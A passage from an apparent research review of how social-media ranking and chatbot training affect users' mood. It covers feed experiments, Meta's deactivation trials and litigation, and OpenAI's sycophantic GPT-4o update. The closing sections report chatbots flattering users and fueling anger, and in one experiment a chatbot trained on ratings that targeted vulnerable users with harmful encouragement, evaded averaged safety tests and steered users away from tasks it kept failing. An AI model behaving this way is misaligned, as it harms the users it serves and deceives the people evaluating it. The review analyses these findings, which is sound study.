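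The effect on attitudes lasted better than the effect on emotions. In the same final survey, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", and people who had seen more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. Piccardi and colleagues compare each to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. They did not follow participants long enough to learn whether the change lasted after people returned to the ordinary feed.

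### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking over a longer period. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers needed no extension to change it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

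Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing, which the study measured by asking about life satisfaction. The published figures imply that switching the algorithm off was unlikely to improve wellbeing by more than about 0.03 SD, roughly half the gain that Allcott and colleagues found from quitting Facebook. The estimate for switching it on is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 0.1 SD. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure moment-to-moment emotion, so their result is compatible with the brief anger that Piccardi and colleagues recorded.

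The political attitudes of people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But people who switched the algorithm off had nearly the same attitudes as those who kept it on.

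A possible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow, and it favoured political activists over news outlets and conservative posts over liberal ones. Some users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feed too. The researchers checked what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the study, and conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts among those who had switched the algorithm on. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they had followed while using it. This may also help explain why Meta's 2020 trial, which only switched its algorithms off, found no change in political attitudes.

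The explanation is plausible but not certain. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off within the study, so the argument combines results from two groups of people who had initially chosen different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and still found the asymmetry. They accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could both lead someone to choose the chronological feed and affect that person's response to the algorithm.

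A temporary change to a feed can also have lasting effects, because the ranking system trains on how users respond to it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the promotion, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Their explanation is that viewers' responses to the clips showed an interest in celebrity videos, so the system kept recommending more of them. The experiment measured use, not mood, but it is a reason to keep measuring after a trial ends, since restoring a setting may not return the feed to its earlier state.

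### Redesigned feeds and wellbeing

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest of the same name that invited researchers to submit their own ranking algorithms. The team chose three entries, added two designs of their own and tested all five for up to six months around the 2024 US election. No independent test of several rankings at once has run longer. An extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some algorithms moved constructive posts up or insulting ones down, while others inserted news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

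Averaged over the five algorithms, the effect on wellbeing was close to zero (−0.003 SD). The questionnaire asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily life, so it covered mood as well as longer-term wellbeing. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 SD. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly under the algorithm that inserted news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes.

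Stray and colleagues also used an in-feed survey to ask people whether reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". They found no significant effect, but they received only 2,297 answers and their estimate was very imprecise, so the result does not contradict the changes in anger that Piccardi and colleagues found.

The main reason for caution about the wellbeing result is that participants had little exposure to the altered feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about eight and a half minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. Half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. Most of their scrolling probably happened on phones, where the extension didn't change their feeds. A platform that changed its ranking everywhere could have a larger effect.

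*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trial in which an extension hid rude or disrespectful posts and comments on the same three platforms for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control groups. At twelve weeks they were still 0.13 SD higher, though that estimate is less certain.

One control group lost a similar share of posts chosen at random, and its members' symptoms did not get worse, so losing posts in general was not the cause. Results were similar in 2024, an election year, and in 2025, so the election does not explain them either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts. Anger hardly changed,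 but loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, a figure that comes from only about 170 people.

The table shows the wellbeing results on one scale, where positive numbers mean people felt better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors or P values.

| Study | Change to the feed | Effect (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | −0.03 | −0.10 to +0.04 |
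| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms, averaged | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | +0.003 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

The result in the last row stands out, but there are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on it. The analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout rates were similar across groups. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms reportedly rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%. If everyone's score had moved by 0.15 SD, the rise would have been closer to 5 points. Either people near the cut-off reacted most or chance inflated the figure.

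Stray and colleagues' algorithm that moved toxic posts down used much the same classifier as the filter but had no such effect. Both results could be right, because people could still reach the posts the algorithm moved down, whereas the filter cut toxic posts from 7.75% of the posts people saw to almost none. The studies also used different questionnaires, one about feeling well and the other about symptoms.

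### What participants knew and who approved the studies

Unlike Facebook's experiment, all of these extension and feed-setting studies recruited volunteers, though some volunteers knew more than others about their treatment. Participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues gave informed consent, and the ethics committee of the University of St. Gallen approved the work. These participants knew which feed they had because they selected it themselves, but people who know their treatment may answer surveys according to what they expect it to do.

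Extension studies usually conceal the details to avoid that problem. Stray and colleagues told recruits that they would collect data and "make small changes to which content you see on social media", but not which algorithm they would get. The organisers included each algorithm in their submission to an institutional review board at the University of California, Berkeley, which approved the study. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers were prepared to drop any algorithm that could not get ethical approval, and planned to debrief participants afterwards. This is a workable compromise because participants agreed to have their feeds changed, and a committee that knew the direction of the changes judged the risk.

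The concealment worked at least in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, where about 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X and others guessed at changes that had not happened. This strengthens the research, because people who do not notice the treatment cannot easily tailor their answers to it. It also suggests that users would be unlikely to notice if a platform made a similar change without asking them.

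Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues disclosed less when recruiting participants. Their advertisements described a paid opportunity to improve one's experience of social media, but did not mention that the extension would hide posts, to avoid attracting people with strong views on toxic content. Columbia University's review board approved the study. The researchers could not have confidently warned participants that a cleaner feed would make them more anxious, because there were theoretical reasons to expect either more or less anxiety. But about 31% of the people analysed already had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression when they joined. Screening volunteers for depression, as Ye and colleagues did, would have protected the most vulnerable people, but it would also have made the results less informative about them.

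Consent from the person who installs an extension does not cover everyone whose posts it collects. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, and most of the people who wrote them presumably did not know. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets, which is less intrusive but still did not involve the people who wrote them.

Obtaining consent also takes a lot of money and effort. Recruitment for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost over $400,000. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 90,000 qualified, some 17,000 installed the extension, and fewer than 10,000 kept it for a week. Roughly four out of five eligible people did not install it, even though payment was on offer. Some probably objected to the software or the paperwork more than to a reordered feed, so this figure doesn't measure opposition to ranking experiments. The low uptake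 does mean that the volunteers were an unusual group, and results from them may not apply to the users who didn't take part.

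## What Meta measured on Facebook and Instagram users

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, can change how Facebook and Instagram rank posts for every user or a random sample, without browser extensions, and it records what those users do next. This has let it run larger trials than any outside researcher. The public knows about some of these trials because Meta agreed in advance to let academics publish the results. Others became public only through documents that an employee leaked or a court forced Meta to hand over.

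### The 2018 ranking change and the angry reaction

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get friends and relatives talking. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change partly on grounds of wellbeing, citing research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. The update was therefore a deliberate attempt to improve the wellbeing of around two billion people, and Facebook released it as an ordinary product change.

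Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described how Facebook's ranking system worked in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how close the user was to the person who posted. The system predicted how likely the user was to take each action, multiplied each probability by the action's points and added up the results.

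A simplified example with invented probabilities shows why the weights matter, though the real system made many more predictions. A user might see either a friend's holiday photo or an infuriating news story.

| Action | Points | Holiday photo | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 2% → 0.10 | 0% → 0 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0% → 0 | 8% → 0.40 |
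| Substantial comment | 30 | 1% → 0.30 | 1% → 0.30 |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **0.75** |
| **Score if "angry" earns 0** | | **0.60** | **0.35** |

The news story ranks first when an angry reaction earns five points and second when such reactions earn none. But angry people also write comments. If the story had a 2% chance of a substantial comment, it would score 0.65 without any points for anger and would still rank above the photo. A ranking system can therefore still reward anger through other signals after one is removed.

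A 2021 *Washington Post* article by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, also based on the leaked documents, traced the history of Facebook's angry reaction. In 2017, Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes. It lowered the weight in steps and cut the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, while making "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3% as much as the likes. The weight can't have mattered much to the average post, though it could have mattered a lot to the posts that drew the most anger.

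### What the leaked documents reported

The evidence that the 2018 formula made posts on Facebook angrier is suggestive, but little of it comes from experiments. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed what they posted because of the new ranking. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. These are the parties' own accounts, and their posts might have become more negative anyway. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. This is a correlation, but it is useful for deciding what to promote.

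According to Merrill and Oremus, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after Facebook cut the angry weight to zero, and their activity did not fall. Their article gives no effect sizes and describes no control group, so it is hard to judge how much the cut achieved. The steady activity is still striking, because some employees had resisted colleagues' efforts to change the weights for fear of losing engagement.

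Facebook did find a trade-off in other internal tests. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that the company had trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and had moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits. In 2021, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described another experiment, from early 2018, in which a Facebook researcher turned off most of the ranking for 0.05% of users. Those users spent longer scrolling and hid 50% more posts, which suggests that they liked the unranked feed less.

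Time spent is difficult to interpret in these results because it does not measure how people felt. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2018 that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. He presented the fall as a sign that people were using Facebook better. In Kantrowitz's account, people spent more time because they could not find what they wanted.

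An angry reaction doesn't necessarily mean that a user's mood has worsened. A person can click "angry" in sympathy with a friend who has been robbed, then scroll on in a good mood. The leaked findings are about what posts contained and what users clicked. Facebook does not appear to have published any measurement of whether the 2018 update improved wellbeing, which Zuckerberg gave as a reason for it.

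### Three months without the ranked feed

The best public test of Facebook's ranking was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly assigned consenting users, 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, to keep the usual ranked feed or see the newest posts first for three months from late September 2020.

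People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological instead of ranked. Participants who kept the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. The equivalent Instagram figures were 107% and 84%, which implies a cut of about a ninth.

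On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of posts containing uncivil language by almost half but increased the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Ranking therefore seems to have promoted incivility while holding back unreliable sources. A law requiring chronological feeds would remove both effects.

The trial found no significant change in political attitudes. One of its main outcomes was "affective polarisation", the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, which is not a measure of mood. The published results do not cover happiness, anxiety or anger during the day, so they do not show whether the ranking affected population mood. The nearest evidence comes from a study of X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which turning the algorithm off for seven weeks had no significant effect on life satisfaction.

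The trial is also a poor test of the 2018 formula. Facebook had cut the angry weight to zero by about the time the trial began, so the "usual" feed no longer rewarded angry reactions directly. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had also introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, which reduced misinformation in the comparison group's ranked feed for part of the study.

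### Six weeks off, compared with one

The same collaboration did measure emotional state in two trials that paid people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott and colleagues report these trials, which produced the improvements of 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Those who clicked were asked what payment they would accept to deactivate, and people willing to do it for $25 a week could join. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

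A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest formed the control group and were offered $25 to stay off for the first week only. When control participants know they are missing the treatment, their expectations can affect their answers. Having everyone quit for at least a week should reduce that bias, though not eliminate it.

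The control group had been back on the platform for five weeks by the final survey, so the trials estimate the effect of five extra weeks away. Any lasting benefit from the first week away would have helped both groups, so the estimate excludes it.

Not everyone who agreed to stay off the platform did so. On a typical day during those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for this, so their figures estimate the effect of staying away completely among people who left because they were paid.

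Leaving Facebook improved happiness by 0.064 SD, depression by 0.039 SD and anxiety by 0.028 SD, though the change in anxiety was small enough to be chance. The improvements from leaving Instagram were smaller but followed the same order. The combined Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The control groups' mood dipped by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and the improvement from leaving either platform was more than half the size of that dip.

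Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other combination of age and sex. This fits the public concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and a test of whether the four groups differed fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). On Facebook, the effects were larger among people over 35. People who started out in a worse emotional state did not gain significantly more, although an earlier, smaller trial by some of the same researchers had found that they did.

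Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and those who did were more liberal and more politically active than other users. Weighting can correct for recorded differences like these, but not for unrecorded ones, such as already wanting a break from Facebook. The final survey opened on the day Meta restored the six-week group's accounts, so the main results give little evidence about whether the improvement lasted once people went back.

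### Why quitting is not the same as reranking

Quitting removes the ranking along with everything else on the platform, including friends' news, groups, adverts and the habit of checking. It also frees time for other things. In phone-tracking data from Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total app use fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps. The trials therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, and provide little evidence about what happens when people put their phones down.

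Facebook's ranking could harm mood by more than the 0.060 SD that people gained by quitting, because quitting also removes whatever on Facebook improves mood. Suppose that contact with friends on Facebook improves mood by 0.04 SD and the ranking worsens it by 0.10 SD. Quitting would then improve mood by 0.06 SD, while switching to a harmless ranking would improve it by 0.10 SD. Or the ranking might do no harm, and all the harm might come from something else on Facebook, such as comparing oneself with others. Only a trial that changes the ranking and asks people how they feel can distinguish these cases.

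Earlier deactivation studies mostly found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues identified seven randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in one with 140, with a precision-weighted average of 0.11 SD. The Meta trials were much larger, so their smaller estimates deserve more weight, but part of the difference may be because their control group also quit for a week.

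### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The deactivation trials removed individuals from Facebook, whereas its rollout across American colleges gave whole communities access at once. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used national surveys of student health to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national trends that affect all colleges equally. It assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both groups of colleges, which no one can check directly.

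Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement from quitting it in 2020. The economists think the most likely explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. Students could do this without a ranked feed, which Facebook did not yet have.

The two figures are close, but they are hard to compare. The students were younger than the people in the 2020 trials, and Facebook had less than a hundredth of the users it had later. The college estimate also includes effects on students who never joined but whose social lives changed because their friends joined. A trial that pays scattered individuals to leave would miss these effects. For a change that reaches everyone, the college study may be the better guide, despite its age and lack of random assignment.

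### Project Mercury

The school districts suing Meta and other social media companies in a federal court in California allege that Meta ran its own deactivation study, called Project Mercury, and buried the result. Their claims appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief based partly on internal documents that Meta had to disclose. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, the study began in 2019 and aimed to explore how the company's apps affected polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interaction.

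In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes an internal document as reporting that these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Some employees disagreed, and one wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", in a message quoted by Firstpost. Legal Reader reports that the districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

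Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its methods were flawed, and that it has long done research and made changes to protect teenagers (HackerNoon summarises the statement). The objection about the media narrative has some basis, because bad press about Facebook could have influenced participants' answers. Allcott and colleagues designed their control group to limit this problem. But a flaw like this is normally a reason to run a better study, and the districts allege that Meta instead abandoned the later stages.

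The passages quoted in press reports give no sample size or effect size, so we can't say whether Mercury found an effect closer to 0.02 SD or 0.47 SD. Several headlines also described it as a study of teenage depression, although the quoted finding refers only to "people who stopped using Facebook". The direction of that finding is credible because most published trials found the same. One of them, with more than 1,600 people, appeared in a leading economics journal in 2020. If the districts' account is accurate, Meta hid that its own researchers had reached a result similar to that of most published trials. This matters more for judging what the company told the public than for estimating the effect of Facebook.

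### What the courts decided in 2026

In 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, twice rejected requests from the companies for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. When ruling on such a request, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request. The rulings therefore mean that a jury could reasonably side with the plaintiffs, but they do not establish that the allegations about Project Mercury are true.

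In February, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let a Kentucky school district take its case to trial. But the order also restated an earlier decision that the district could not base its claims on the "use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement". Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for publishing other people's content, and the First Amendment barred claims over several such features. The surviving claims concerned matters such as weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. The judge had not ruled out liability for failing to warn users about known risks. In this litigation, a company may be safer from claims about how its feed ranks posts than from claims that it failed to disclose risks it knew about.

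In June, Gonzalez Rogers ruled in a case brought by the attorneys general of 29 states. *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that a jury should decide whether Meta had misled the public by denying that its products were addictive. The evidence she cited included a 2019 email to Zuckerberg about "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed wellbeing. Two years later, Zuckerberg said publicly that the research he had seen showed social apps could have positive effects on mental health. Both statements could be true, since an app can help some people and harm others, but they illustrate the gap between internal and public statements that the states wanted a jury to assess.

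A trial on whether Meta had concealed harms to young people seems to have ended without a verdict on the states' claims. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and the 29 states.

Juries have found against Meta in two other cases, which have less bearing on mood research because neither jury had to decide how much Facebook or Instagram changes the average user's mood. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and awarded her $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, partly by exposing them to predators. Digital Journal's *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mn to abate 'public nuisance'* (2026) reports a further award in August.

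### Findings that stay inside the company

Outsiders cannot ask for a study they don't know exists. The documents about Project Mercury surfaced about five years after the research, and only because school districts had sued and could demand internal records. Getting records through lawsuits is slow and contested. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the highest court in Washington, D.C., refused to overturn orders requiring Meta to disclose communications about its research on young users' wellbeing. In the California litigation, a judge told Meta to recheck its claims of legal privilege over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

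Partial disclosure can also mislead. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), the state attorneys general accused Meta of promoting one measure of how common harmful experiences were while suppressing an internal survey that conflicted with it. A regulator who saw only the published measure would have had no reason to suspect a problem. An internal document cited in the June ruling suggested that tools such as "Take a Break" were useful as "proof points" but did not reduce how much people used the app.

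Unpublished results are not always damaging. In Project Daisy, Meta tested hiding like counts on posts, hoping to relieve the pressure on teenagers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the test had not changed overall measures of wellbeing. Publishing that result would have helped lawmakers considering a ban on visible like counts, and would have done Meta little harm. Leaks and lawsuits are unlikely to reveal such results, because the people behind them are usually looking for evidence of harm.

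Liability may also discourage companies from measuring harm. If a company measures harm and does nothing, future plaintiffs can use the results as evidence that it knew, so it may prefer not to measure and to say that the science is uncertain. Companies had already learned from Facebook's 2012 experiment that publishing results could bring more trouble than staying silent. A duty to assess risks and disclose the assessments, like the one the European Union has introduced, at least means that not measuring is no longer the safer choice.

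The 2020 collaboration dealt with part of the problem by contract. The outside academics had final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, they took no payment from Meta, and Meta could not block publication. The researchers filed their plan before the final survey, which made it hard to drop an unwelcome outcome later. These safeguards probably explain why the public has a full account of one Meta deactivation study and only fragments of another. But Meta still had to agree to the project. Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project appointed to observe it, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023 and did not recommend it as a model. The results on emotional state were not published until April 2025, four and a half years after the participants got their accounts back.

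## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's research on its users' feelings took years to become public, but OpenAI explained a failed update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, a week after releasing it. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had trained and tested the new version and why its checks had failed.

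The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither post states how many people used the faulty version.

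Some of the flattery was merely silly. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. But OpenAI also described the model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and these faults are more serious because people consult the chatbot when they are upset.

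The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include that version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

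### What is known about users' mood

No published study measured the update's effect on users' mood. OpenAI described what the chatbot wrote, and users may have reacted to those responses in different ways. Some probably enjoyed the praise while others found it creepy. An angry person who hears that their anger is justified might get angrier, or might feel understood and calm down.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. Asking those users and a comparison group a few survey questions about their mood could have produced a randomised estimate of how the update affected it.

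Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some families have sued OpenAI. The cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and case reports can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It took that sample after GPT-5 came out and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so the estimate can't show whether the April update made things worse. Controlled trials of chatbots made deliberately warmer provide better evidence about mood, though they tested other models.

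### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns, much as the points for an angry reaction affected what Facebook's ranking promoted.

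The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| User ratings | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Combined, with ratings at 20%** | **0.66** | **0.56** |
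| **Combined, with ratings at 50%** | **0.60** | **0.65** |

The candid reply always scores higher on the primary signal. But once user ratings make up more than 40% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher overall, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how strongly such training amplifies a bias. In an idealised version of the standard method, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every reply that agrees earns one more unit of reward than every reply that corrects the user. After training, the model agrees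 about 40% of the time if β is 1, and about 65% if β is 2. A model that never agreed with false claims would not start to, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The analysis is about false claims, so it applies less directly to a chatbot that encourages someone's anger, where there may be no fact to get wrong.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of human judgements about chatbot answers to test whether people prefer to be flattered. Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare two answers and vote, is probably the closest to ChatGPT's ratings. Its users showed a fairly weak preference for validation. The winning answer was more validating than the loser 28.4% of the time and less validating 19.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims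 that the researchers' grading system judged invalid, the gap grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. Someone who wants to hear that they were right to scream at their sister may be in this category. A modest average preference can therefore include a strong preference for validation in the conversations where validation does the most harm.

In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from people recruited in five countries to study diverse values, the more validating answers to invalid moral claims instead did slightly worse, by 2.3 points. How a company collects feedback therefore seems to matter a good deal.

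User ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and suspected that changes to memory and training data had also contributed. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some support for the suspicion about memory. They found that placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI's account doesn't report the effect of removing each change separately, so we don't know how much each one contributed.

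It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for years but was apparently using them in this way for the first time. But OpenAI's first post described teaching models with these ratings as normal practice. Perhaps the April update used the ratings more directly or gave them more weight.

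### How a chatbot can learn to manipulate people

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played users, who talked to it and gave its replies something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the small model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

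In one scenario, users told the chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began encouraging them. The researchers never told it to influence anyone's feelings. Its replies varied at random, the more encouraging ones got better ratings, and training made replies like those more common.

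The researchers then made the experiment more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour is hard to detect with a test that averages over many users, and the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests.

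Two remedies did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some scenarios. In one scenario, the chatbot's booking tool kept failing, and the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

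The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it happened in ChatGPT. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and used scenarios where they expected trouble. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but they were small compared with commercial chatbots. OpenAI's account does not mention the model treating vulnerable users differently, but the company's published results are all averages, so they wouldn't rule it out.

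### Why the release checks did not stop the update

OpenAI's first check was a set of offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed prompts. They covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the new version did well. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

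Staff then tested the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's account understates how much its staff knew.

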